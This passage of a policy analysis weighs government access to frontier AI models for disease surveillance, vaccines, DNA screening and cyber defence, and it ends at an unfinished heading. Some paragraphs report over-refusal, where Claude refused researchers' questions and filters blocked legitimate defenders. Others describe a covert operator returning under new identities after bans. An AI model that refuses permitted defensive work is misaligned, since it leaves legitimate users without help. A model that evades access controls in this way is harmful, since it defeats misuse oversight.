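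SecureBio also did not report whether a smaller or older model would have worked as well. To find out, it could give the same reads to conventional software, a small open-weight model and a frontier model. If the small model did nearly as well as the frontier model, a health agency could run it on its own computers and avoid sending data to an outside company.

### Scanning the news and forecasting

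Some systems look for outbreaks by scanning news stories, hospital records, pharmacy sales or internet searches for signs that people are falling ill, without taking any samples. BioRadar, a model from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, combines several such sources with genetic and environmental data and uses machine learning to find unusual patterns. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former US policymakers, has called for investment in AI-enabled disease surveillance, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026).

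Pandemic detection is difficult mainly because dangerous outbreaks are very rare and reports of illness are very common. If a program reads 10,000 local reports a week and wrongly raises an alarm over 1% of them, it produces 100 false alarms a week, or 5,200 a year. Even if one dangerous outbreak begins each year and the program always catches it, officials still have to find that one alarm among 5,201. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% leaves about 520 false alarms a year, which a well-staffed team could check. A claim that a system "would have caught" a past outbreak therefore means little without a count of how often it would have raised false alarms.

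Tests on past outbreaks can also overstate how well a language model detects new ones, because its training data may include the outcome. A model trained on text from 2025 has been trained on thousands of articles explaining that a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan in December 2019 was the start of a pandemic. If it raises the alarm when given the first news reports from Wuhan, those later articles may be the reason. DARPA avoided a similar problem in its hacking contest by writing new flaws. For outbreaks, researchers can use events that happened after the model's training ended, or run the system for a year and record every alarm as it occurs.

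A model that forecasts disease accurately may still fail to detect a new outbreak. It can predict next month's influenza admissions, which helps a hospital plan its beds, simply because influenza follows the seasons, and then miss a new disease. Link, Garrido and colleagues (2026) argue in *Wastewater Surveillance as an Event Detection System* that most evaluations measure how closely wastewater data follow case numbers or how well they predict them, when officials mainly need to know that an outbreak has begun or peaked. Their study of COVID-19 in 281 US counties tries to detect those two events. Language models that forecast disease need the same kind of test before a government takes their accuracy as evidence that they can provide early warning.

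### Was analysis the bottleneck in COVID-19?

The COVID-19 pandemic is a useful check on how much faster analysis might have helped. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list several failures of monitoring in the months when the virus first spread:

| Date | What happened | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | The virus probably spread in Wuhan for weeks before China reported it on 31 December | Reporting |
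| 10 January 2020 | China's disease-control agency shared the genome, within 48 hours of obtaining the first sequences | Little delay |
| Late January | The virus was spreading in several US cities, but hospital data looked like an ordinary influenza season | Lack of tests |
| February | The only authorised US test gave invalid results, and other laboratories could not use their own on patients | Faulty manufacturing and regulation |

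Analysis was one of the fastest steps. If software had published the genome as soon as the first sequences were ready, the world would have gained at most two days. US regulators did not relax their testing rules until late February, about seven weeks after the genome appeared.

Better software, including an AI model reading hospital records, could not have made up for the missing tests in January. Hospital monitoring systems recorded a rise in coughs and fevers, which happens every winter. Doctors did not routinely test these patients for influenza, so the records contained little to distinguish the new disease from flu.

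South Korea found its first case on 20 January, the same day as the United States, and had the same testing technology. But its existing emergency rules let private laboratories start testing quickly, and it contained its first outbreak without a national lockdown. The two countries differed in other ways, so testing may not explain the whole contrast. Still, American universities and companies could have run accurate tests in February if the rules had allowed it.

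Other systems failed because their designers had prepared for a different threat. BioWatch, a US programme begun in 2003, draws air through about 600 collectors in more than thirty areas and tests it for known biological weapons. Results take 12 to 36 hours. BioWatch played no part in detecting COVID-19, because the virus wasn't on its list and spread from person to person in places without collectors.

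Wastewater testing was the main success. Researchers found the virus in sewage four to seven days before a matching rise in cases. If infections double every four days, they grow by a factor of 2 to 3.4 in that time. But the researchers were testing for a known virus. Between 2021 and 2024, the US government spent about $500 million on a national wastewater system that covers 47% of the population, and that system also relies mainly on tests for known pathogens.

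Sherwood-Randall and colleagues conclude that the tools for better monitoring already exist and that the urgent work is in governance, funding and institutional design. Their account supports that conclusion. They also regard AI as the only practical way to combine the huge amounts of data a continuous national system would produce. The two positions are compatible. Analysis caused little of the delay in 2020 because there was so little data to analyse. Governments would first have to build the collection system, but once a country sequences samples from hundreds of sites every day, analysis could become a bottleneck, as SecureBio found when flagged reads began to overwhelm its staff.

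### Deciding what an alarm means

More sequencing will also produce more false alarms. In 2025 a contractor sequencing US city wastewater found fragments of the COVID-19 virus together with genetic material that looked artificial. It told senior health officials that it could not rule out something malicious. The Center for Health Security reports that experts took several days to establish that the material had contaminated the sample in the laboratory.

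If that virus had been real and the experts had taken four days to check, infections could have doubled in that time. A frontier model might have suggested contamination sooner, but a model given only the contractor's report would have lacked the same information the officials lacked. The report was full of unexplained technical terms and did not say how the contractor had collected the samples or why it was testing them.

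A correct test result can also mislead health officials if it doesn't show where the virus came from. During the 2024 outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in American dairy cows, laboratories found H5 influenza in wastewater from several sites, but the test couldn't show whether it came from people or cows. Health departments launched expensive investigations and eventually traced the virus to milk-processing plants and to water from washing farm vehicles.

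The meaning of a result depends on where the sample came from. The Center for Health Security explains that anthrax in the wastewater of Uvalde, Texas, is expected because the bacterium lives in the local soil and water, whereas a detection of Nipah virus in Nashville would probably be a laboratory error. Using a model with access to local records to help officials make such distinctions seems promising. As a simpler remedy, the white paper recommends that officials agree in advance on levels of concern, what to do at each level and who has the authority to act.

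*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes a case from 2023 in which agreeing on a trigger in advance worked. H5N1 had infected a father in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already chosen sustained spread between people as its trigger. Health officials compared admissions at nearby emergency rooms with those of earlier years and found nothing unusual, so Panjabi advised waiting. The comparison needed only ordinary statistics and someone who could get the data quickly.

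PulseNet, the US network that tracks food poisoning, is a larger example. When it adopted genome sequencing, it also introduced standard methods, shared data systems and training for state and local staff. The Center for Health Security credits the network with preventing an estimated 270,000 illnesses and saving $500 million a year. PulseNet looks for known bacteria, which is easier than recognising a new virus, but the white paper argues that a programme for unknown pathogens needs the same preparation.

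Money and authority are harder to arrange. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, US spending on monitoring rises in a crisis and falls afterwards. A centre in the Department of Homeland Security was given the job of combining agencies' data in 2007 but has never managed it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend a dedicated multi-year fund and a centre that can set binding standards for sharing data. An agency with a capable model would still need both, because the model cannot compare data that other agencies have not shared.

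Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also want early warnings to reach national-security officials quickly. But intelligence agencies may want to classify a suspicious result that scientists need to share in order to check it. Some people already fear that governments will use sewage data to watch particular groups, and a town that distrusts the programme can refuse to take part. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore propose removing human genetic material from the data, banning the police and immigration authorities from using the data unless a law expressly allows it, and setting clear rules for when security agencies may see it.

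## What the evidence shows on vaccines, drugs and DNA screening

After officials detect an outbreak, people still need vaccines or drugs. Screening DNA orders can help earlier, by stopping an attacker from obtaining dangerous genetic material. AI developers now offer their models for both kinds of work. The public evidence consists mainly of announced plans, a few laboratory results and the timetables of real vaccines.

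### OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense on 29 May 2026, with separate routes to GPT-Rosalind for outside developers and for government teams.

On the developer track, OpenAI pays for outside groups to use the model. Universities, non-profits, government-affiliated teams and small or medium-sized companies can apply from anywhere in the world. Applicants use the form in OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* to explain how they will share their results, prevent misuse and control access. OpenAI prefers projects that will make their results widely available.

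US and allied teams on the government track need an approved public-health or biodefence mission. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that OpenAI had briefed the White House and was starting to bring in federal public-health agencies.

Three institutions described their plans at the launch. The right-hand column is a judgement about what evidence would show that the model had helped.

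| Institution | Plan | Evidence of a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Interpret complex data, pick stronger countermeasure candidates and connect design, simulation and experiments | Candidates that do better in the laboratory than those chosen without the model |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Build the model into a system that screens altered enzymes for treatments and for studying new biological threats | More useful enzymes from each round of tests |
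| Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) | Speed up vaccine development, including against Ebola | Fewer days from identifying a virus to having usable doses |

By early December 2026, no results from any of the three projects were publicly known. In its June plan, OpenAI promised to publish general findings where safe, and called for measurements that separate "promising demonstrations from validated progress". Six months is a short time for laboratory research, so the lack of public results does not mean that the projects have failed.

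Access has grown faster than the evidence. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind available to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). A month later, it announced sponsored access for university laboratories in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*.

When the programme began, OpenAI's most concrete laboratory result came from an earlier project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In February 2026 the two companies reported that an automated laboratory directed by GPT-5 had cut the cost of making proteins without growing living cells (cell-free protein synthesis) by about 40%. Buntz points out that laboratory robots, access to scientific papers and people who prepared the samples all contributed, so the saving reflects the whole system more than the model.

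### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards against certain risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the US government on the Life Sciences Verification Program, to give scientists access to the model's advanced biology skills. The programme resembles OpenAI's vetted access, but covers life-sciences work more generally.

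Anthropic also gives researchers free use of Claude through its AI for Science programme. *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) lists 20 partners in an expansion of the programme, which supports research in many fields. Having some projects in biology or medicine is not enough to make it a biodefence programme.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is a specialised AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Anyone can use its database of predicted shapes, so a government vaccine laboratory can benefit from it without special access to a general-purpose frontier model.

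Anthropic has a promising result in protein design. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1*, the company reported that Mythos 5.1 designed proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target, as an antibody does. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%, and outside laboratories validated the results.

If each design has an independent chance of working, a laboratory that wants a 95% chance of at least one success has to test 19 to 29 designs at the typical success rates, but only five at a rate of 50%. Laboratories can test many designs at the same time, so the higher rate would save more materials and labour than time. A protein that binds well may still be unsafe, break down too quickly in the body or fail to reach the infected tissue.

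### From a genetic sequence to protection

A vaccine or drug has to pass through several steps after scientists read a pathogen's genetic sequence:

| Step | What happens | What a model can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Scientists choose the part of the pathogen to use in a vaccine, or a molecule that might block the pathogen | Most of the work |
| Laboratory test | Researchers try the candidates in cells and animals | The list of candidates, but not the time that cells and animals take to respond |
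| Trial | Volunteers receive the product so that researchers can check its safety and then its effectiveness | Paperwork, the choice of sites and data analysis |
| Manufacture | Factories make, purify and check the doses | The search for better production methods |
| Distribution | Health workers transport the doses and give them to people | Planning |

CEPI's goal, the 100 Days Mission, is to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic pathogen. Distribution comes afterwards. The history of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, one of the fastest ever developed, shows how much of that time a better design tool could save:

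| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the published genome to the final design | 10 to 13 January | 3 |
| Making the first batch for a trial | 13 January to 7 February | 25 |
| Checking the batch, getting permission and vaccinating the first volunteer | 7 February to 16 March | 38 |
| Trials, up to emergency authorisation in the United States | 16 March to 18 December | 277 |
| Total | | 343 |

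If design had taken no time, Moderna's total would have been 340 days, with 63 to make a batch and reach the first volunteer and 277 for trials and authorisation. Under CEPI's 100-day goal, eliminating a three-day design stage would give a team 100 days for the remaining work instead of 97. If that team took as long as Moderna to make a batch and reach the first volunteer, it would have 37 days left for trials and authorisation.

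Messenger-RNA vaccines like Moderna's are unusually quick to design, because the manufacturer can reuse most of an earlier product and change the genetic instructions. An AI model could save more time on a new drug, because researchers may have to spend months or years searching for a suitable molecule. But the drug would still need the same kinds of laboratory tests and trials as any other.

A model might save more time by helping with a vaccine's trial than by helping to design the vaccine. An efficacy trial usually compares how many people fall ill with and without the vaccine, so it has to continue until enough participants have fallen ill. If a trial needs 50 cases and five participants fall ill each week, it takes ten weeks. If a better forecast leads the organisers to sites with ten cases a week, the trial takes five weeks. That saves 35 days, far more than instant design would have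 saved Moderna.

CEPI is already paying for forecasting of this kind. Its *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) describes three projects, costing $3.9 million, that combine case reports, laboratory results, viral genomes and data on people's movements. Their forecasts are meant to guide the Ebola response and support vaccine trials. Conventional epidemiological models can also make such forecasts, so finding out what a frontier model adds would require comparing it with a conventional one.

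Design tools could be more valuable before an outbreak. Scientists can develop and test vaccines against members of each dangerous virus family in advance, then adapt the closest one when a new virus appears. A model could help them cover more families. Somebody still has to pay for laboratory work and early trials of vaccines that may never be used.

### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

The outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has been a hard test of the 100-day goal. It is caused by the Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the Zaire virus that caused most of the best-known Ebola outbreaks. The World Health Organization declared an emergency on 17 May 2026, twelve days before OpenAI announced that it was giving CEPI access to GPT-Rosalind.

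Scientists had known about the Bundibugyo virus since 2007, but nobody had brought a vaccine against it to market. Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* treats this as an economic problem. A company that develops a vaccine for rare outbreaks in poor countries cannot expect many sales, however good its design tools are.

The 100 days, counted from the emergency declaration, ended on 25 August. Two days later, CEPI announced up to $16.5 million for the fifth vaccine candidate it was supporting (*African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials*, 2026). That candidate had not yet finished laboratory and animal testing.

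At the end of November, about 197 days after the declaration, the first vaccine designed specifically for Bundibugyo ebolavirus entered a trial to test whether it worked. The University of Oxford developed it with the Serum Institute of India. By then, the DRC had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC*.

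Another vaccine in the same trial, Ervebo, needed no design work. It already had a licence against the Zaire virus, and researchers wanted to know whether it also protected against Bundibugyo. The trial still began only in October, at least 137 days after the declaration, so the delay must have come from other work, such as reviewing the evidence and organising a trial during an epidemic.

Much of the new money also goes to steps after design. In October the US government awarded the non-profit research organisation IAVI (2026) $36 million, under a contract worth up to $99 million, for another Bundibugyo vaccine. The award covers production methods, manufacturing and a first trial. IAVI leads the project. One partner makes the first doses, another would expand production, and a third would fill the vials.

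Saving even a little time is worthwhile in an outbreak this large. Between 25 October and 30 November, the country confirmed about 57 new cases and 31 deaths a day. A vaccine that stopped all new infections could have prevented about 170 cases and 90 deaths if it had arrived three days sooner. Saving a month at the trial stage could have prevented about ten times as many.

Hospitals and health workers also need funding before a crisis. Buntz reports that President Trump's 2027 budget request would cut the federal preparedness office's budget by $356 million and abolish a programme that prepares hospitals for emergencies, while sparing vaccine development and the national stockpile. After such cuts, a country could design a countermeasure sooner but still struggle to give it to patients.

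### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often order DNA from specialist companies. A customer sends the company a genetic sequence, and software compares it with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, staff examine the order and check whether the customer is a legitimate laboratory with a good reason for the request. The company can then make the DNA, ask for more information or refuse the order.

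Screening software also has to recognise dangerous proteins that AI tools have redesigned. In a study in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) worked with makers of screening software on an upgrade. The upgraded programs flagged an average of about 97% of the redesigned proteins that the researchers considered most likely to work. As in the coordinated disclosure of software flaws, the team published only after the makers had developed the upgrade.

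The researchers did not make the proteins, so they had to predict by computer which ones would work. The tools still missed about 3% of the most worrying group. The upgrade also protects only the companies that install it, and its makers will have to keep improving it as protein-design tools change. The 97% detection rate comes from one test and is not the chance of stopping an attacker, which also depends on customer checks and on whether every supplier screens its orders.

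General-purpose reasoning models could help at the review stage. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of OpenAI's first partners, is testing GPT-Rosalind in a system that assesses what a sequence might do as well as what it resembles. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, SecureDNA is also using the model for DNA screening. A useful trial would run the same mix of harmless and worrying orders through existing software with and without GPT-Rosalind, then compare missed threats and false alarms.

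In this case, the screening company needs the model, and the government may not need it at all. One upgrade to widely used screening software can protect many laboratories, just as a software supplier's patch protects many customers. Governments can help by sharing information about threats and requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders. In *Anthropic report*, a physician's commentary on AI and biological weapons, Gounder (2026) identifies gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules for risky research. An agency could close some of those gaps without AI.

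### A laboratory trial with novices

A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether AI advice helps inexperienced people do practical biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the other could use the internet but not the models.

In two groups of about equal size, 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core tasks (roughly four people), compared with 6.6% of those without it (roughly five). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

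Other results in the trial were slightly more favourable to AI. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, although chance could explain this difference too. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit for these novices, but not a moderate one.

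The low completion rates in both groups support the view that physical work limits how much written advice can help. A beginner following a model's instructions still has to measure tiny amounts of liquid, keep samples uncontaminated and notice when cells are dying. Better advice may help with some of these problems, especially if a model can examine photographs of the work, but practice and equipment still matter.

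The result cannot be applied directly to government scientists, who already know how to work in a laboratory. A model that suggests a better experiment may help them much more than it helps a novice. Trained attackers could benefit in the same way. The trial is reassuring mainly about the risk from people with little skill using the AI models of 2025.

As of October 2026, there was no known comparable trial with 2026 models. This is a serious gap, because models improved considerably after the summer of 2025. Researchers should also run a trial with experts on a harmless defensive task, such as improving a diagnostic test, to measure the benefit that public-health agencies hope to gain.

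### Whether help for defenders also helps attackers

Critics of wider access can object that a model that helps biodefence researchers could also help people make weapons. Anthropic has acknowledged that it is "often difficult to distinguish between" beneficial and harmful uses (Fox Business, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*).

The developers reply that they can give strong tools to trusted institutions, monitor how people use them and withdraw access if something goes wrong. OpenAI also bars approved users from planning, conducting or improving dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen more harmful properties. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor safety.

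Refusing access also has a downside, because filters that protect a public model can block a vaccine researcher who asks a legitimate question. Anthropic reported that the biology safeguards on its newer models blocked 85% fewer harmless medical questions than the original safeguards on Fable 5, but a question does not always show who is asking or why. Vetting gives the company that information.

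The biological cases that Anthropic reported in September partly support both sides. Filters kept the bird-flu researcher on weaker models throughout an exchange of thousands of messages, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. But the operator of the covert platform returned under new identities after Anthropic's bans. Checking an institution's identity before granting access should make such returns harder, though it does not stop a trusted employee from misusing an account or a thief from stealing one.

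The risk that someone steals or misuses access rises with the number of institutions that have it. If each one had a 0.1% chance of this per year, the chance of at least one case in a year would be about 10% with 100 institutions and about 63% with 1,000. Opening a programme to many more laboratories therefore requires better monitoring as well as more applications from good researchers.

Monitoring can conflict with confidentiality, because a health agency may not want an AI company to store patient records or unpublished work on a pathogen. Under Anthropic's newer arrangement, customers keep their own data and automatic checks run where it is stored. This protects privacy better, but the company's investigators would presumably find it harder to study a pattern of suspicious requests over several weeks.

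The reply from developers is more convincing for some tasks than for others. Staff at a DNA-screening company need to assess sequences that others submit, but they don't need instructions for making a pathogen. Vaccine designers need more detailed biological information, but they can often work with harmless fragments. Studying what makes a new threat dangerous is riskier because the findings may help an attacker. The Johns Hopkins laboratory plans to characterise new threats, so an account there needs stricter limits than one used to plan vaccine deliveries.

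Outsiders also need a way to check the developers' judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's conclusion about chemical and biological risk relies largely on subjective evidence. The company gave outside evaluators a near-final model to test for several other dangers, but it disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. Governments have biologists with the necessary security clearances and could require such an assessment before giving a model to their own laboratories.

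## Whether the benefit needs broad national-security deployment

Axios' *Scoop* reported, citing two unnamed sources, that in April 2026 the NSA, an intelligence agency, was using Mythos Preview while CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, did not have it. Access in this case differed between agencies, although proponents of government access often speak of "government" as a single user.

If most of the protection comes from a few narrow defensive uses, a country can have it without making frontier models generally available to its armed forces and intelligence agencies. But it may have to deploy them broadly if defence can't be separated from attack and espionage in practice.

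### Two months without the model

CISA knew about Mythos Preview from the start because Anthropic briefed the agency in early April, while the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing the model. The Treasury was negotiating for access, and the White House's national cyber director was discussing access for civilian agencies in general.

Kelley (2026) reported on 11 June, in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, that officials had considered having CISA use Mythos to scan other agencies' networks. Six days later, DiMolfetta reported that CISA had received access about a week earlier but still had no clear guidance from the White House.

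CISA therefore waited about two months after Glasswing began. If defenders' lead time is four to ten months, the wait used up between a fifth and a half of it. American defenders did not lose all of that time, because Glasswing's partners were repairing their own products. But until the wait ended, CISA could not begin the audit of federal code that it was reportedly running by July.

Nobody has publicly explained the delay. Axios mentions turmoil at CISA, which had lost more than a third of its staff and faced a proposed budget cut of up to $707 million. Anthropic's choice of partners or unsettled White House policy could also have been the cause. The delay shows that civilian access needs a separate decision. It is weaker evidence that officials put attack ahead of defence, because the NSA also protects military and intelligence networks. In Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic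 AI model that spots cyber flaws*, a person familiar with several intelligence agencies said the agencies wanted secure code as well as a way to find weaknesses in networks.

In June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations" and that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to adapt the model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. One person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. It was unclear whether the NSA had used it in a live operation or whether Anthropic's engineers had helped with any. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

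Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* and articles in other outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on the same original report, so they do not independently confirm it. If the story is accurate, one of the first agencies to have Mythos was also using it for attack within about two months of Anthropic introducing it as a defensive tool. A promise of narrow use would then need some form of enforcement. The story contains no evidence about whether the offensive work made American networks safer.

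### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, and it held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon maintained that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

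The government responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously kept for foreign adversaries. The lawsuits that followed have produced opposite results:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announce that the government will stop using Anthropic's products |
| 3 March | Hegseth bars Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain under two separate laws |
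| 26 March | A federal judge in California temporarily blocks the action under one law |
| April | An appeals court in Washington leaves the action under the other law in force |
| 27 August | The California judge rules the first action unlawful |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the second by two votes to one |
| October | Anthropic asks all the judges of that court to reconsider |
| 18 November | The government asks them to refuse |

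The two courts reached different results mainly because they applied different laws. The California judge applied a law about sabotage by "an adversary" and found that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith was not one. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the court there held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive.

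The case was still open in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because that court has reversed rulings favourable to the executive in three major cases since 2018. Former national-security officials also disagree with the Pentagon, and Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those supporting a rehearing.

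Both sides in the dispute were arguing about forms of broad deployment, so it doesn't test whether defensive use can be kept apart from general military use. Anthropic wanted two exclusions and otherwise accepted military work. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon was still using Claude in March to support its bombing campaign in Iran. Neither exclusion would stop an agency from scanning its code, sorting bug reports or developing a vaccine. The surveillance exclusion could affect defensive work if an agency wanted to search Americans' internet traffic for signs of intruders, but none of the reports on the dispute mentions such a case.

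The Pentagon's ban covered much more than the two uses in dispute. The department ordered Claude removed from all its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it for Pentagon work. A contractor that used Claude to check military software for flaws would have had to stop, even though nobody objected to that task. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* reports that the NSA was exempt. If so, an agency doing offensive work was allowed to keep using Claude while others lost it as a defensive tool.

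ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the September ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the federal government as a whole, so it does not prevent CISA from using Mythos. A government can therefore, at least legally, deploy a model in its civilian agencies without deploying it in most of its military.

One of the Pentagon's arguments does bear directly on defence. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Network defenders face a milder version of this problem. A model may refuse to help them analyse malware or test an exploit because the work can look like an attack, and a refusal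 during an intrusion would delay the response.

An agency can reduce this risk by testing a model on its own tasks beforehand and keeping a second supplier's model ready. By May, the Pentagon had signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. A specialised version that refuses fewer requests from vetted defenders would also help, and the supplier could offer it without dropping its limits on weapons or surveillance.

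### How the developers choose their users

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members itself, and they were supposed to use Mythos Preview on their own code and on open-source code that many others depend on. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered them $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security work. Members who joined later had to meet security requirements and came from more than 15 countries.

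These rules suit a short head start because the people who find the flaws can often repair them. But they let a private company decide which public bodies can defend themselves with its best model, and CISA was not among the first members. *Policy Pulse* also mentions the objection that giving some companies such an advantage over competitors may break antitrust law.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber accepts a wider range of users, including vetted agencies at every level of government, so a city's security team could qualify as well as a national one. Its vetted tiers include access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model enhanced for security work. OpenAI also proposes to extend the programme to allied democracies over time.

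Under both schemes, it is easier to check who the users are than what they do with the model. A developer can watch for suspicious requests on its own servers, but a request to find a flaw in a router looks much the same whether the user wants to repair the flaw or use it to spy. If an agency runs the model on its own classified network, the developer may not see the requests. Enforcing a rule that limits the agency to defence would then depend on the agency's own records and on inspectors with access to them.

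### Proposals for a larger government role

Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, who helped to develop the idea of differential access, think neither company has a plan for organisations that lack the staff to use a model. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, propose a government programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US effort that paid for and bought COVID-19 vaccines. It would have three jobs:

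- **Triage** means deciding which defenders to help first. Ee and Kraprayoon favour energy, water, transport and communications, along with software and devices that many sectors share.
- **Translation** means turning a general model into a tool that a hospital or water company can run. National laboratories could test it on digital twins, which are working simulations of the real equipment.
- **Distribution** means sending engineers to install the tools and train the staff, because many of these organisations can't hire such people themselves.

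The US health research agency ARPA-H is already investing more than $40 million in UPGRADE, a programme building tools to find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. One team is making a digital twin of an entire hospital. The $500 million in matching credits that Kertai and Castro propose would help a hospital less if nobody there could use them.

Almost all of this work is civilian. Ee and Kraprayoon's main military priority is nuclear command and control. They also note that armed forces depend on civilian ports and other infrastructure outside their bases, so some of the most useful protection for the military would go to organisations that defence ministries don't run.

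### What each defensive task requires

The next table lists the defensive tasks cited most often in the case for government access. The last two columns are judgements based on the nature of the data and the trials described earlier. "Narrowest arrangement" means the most limited access that would still let the agency do the whole task.

| Task | Agency | Data | Classified network? | Narrowest arrangement |
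|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning public code | The department that owns the code | Published source code | No | An ordinary commercial account and engineers to check the findings |
| Scanning closed civilian code | The owner, or CISA on its behalf | Private code and system settings | No, but an approved government cloud | A model that can open only named repositories |
| Hardening military systems | The system's owner, with the NSA's defensive staff | Secret designs, code and network plans | Usually | A separate installation for the team that does the hardening |
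| Sorting vulnerability reports | CISA and its partners | Details of unpatched flaws | No, but tight security | A model inside the clearinghouse |
| Threat hunting on civilian networks | CISA and each department | Activity logs and malware | Rarely | A model on the log system, with a ban on other uses of the logs |
| Warning of foreign attacks | The NSA or GCHQ | Intercepted messages | Yes | An installation for a warning team, with a duty to pass warnings on |
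| Detecting outbreaks | The CDC or the UK Health Security Agency | Genetic sequences and health records | No | A model that receives only flagged results |
| Developing countermeasures | Public laboratories and manufacturers | Research data | Rarely | Vetted accounts limited to approved projects |

Only two of the eight tasks normally require a model on a classified network, and neither requires deploying it throughout the agency. A team can use a model to harden a missile-warning system without giving it to the unit that hacks foreign phones. So there is a useful middle option between civilian access and broad deployment, which is to give a military or intelligence agency a model for specific defensive tasks.

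However, the number of tasks is a poor guide to their importance. Intercepting one message about a planned attack on the power grid could matter more than repairing thousands of websites. The public evidence is also much better for the unclassified tasks, so the table can't show how much benefit the two classified ones add.

Threat hunting, which means searching a network for intruders that the alarms have missed, has become more urgent since the spring. On 30 November CISA warned that it had responded to many incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of their work. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the victims included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators.

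CISA did not give the number of incidents, but it said the agents let attackers move faster and reach more targets while using the same methods and kinds of flaw as before. The defences it recommended were ordinary too, such as collecting logs in one protected place, taking systems off the internet and deciding in advance who may cut off an infected machine. A model could help staff read those logs, but civilian agencies hold them, so an NSA analyst with Mythos can't search them without some arrangement to share them.

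Eight separate arrangements would each need a contract, a security review and someone to administer them, and agencies can be slow at all three. A general licence for the whole government would be quicker to buy. But an agency can buy in bulk and still restrict use, just as a hospital buys drugs centrally and controls who can prescribe them.

### The case for broad deployment

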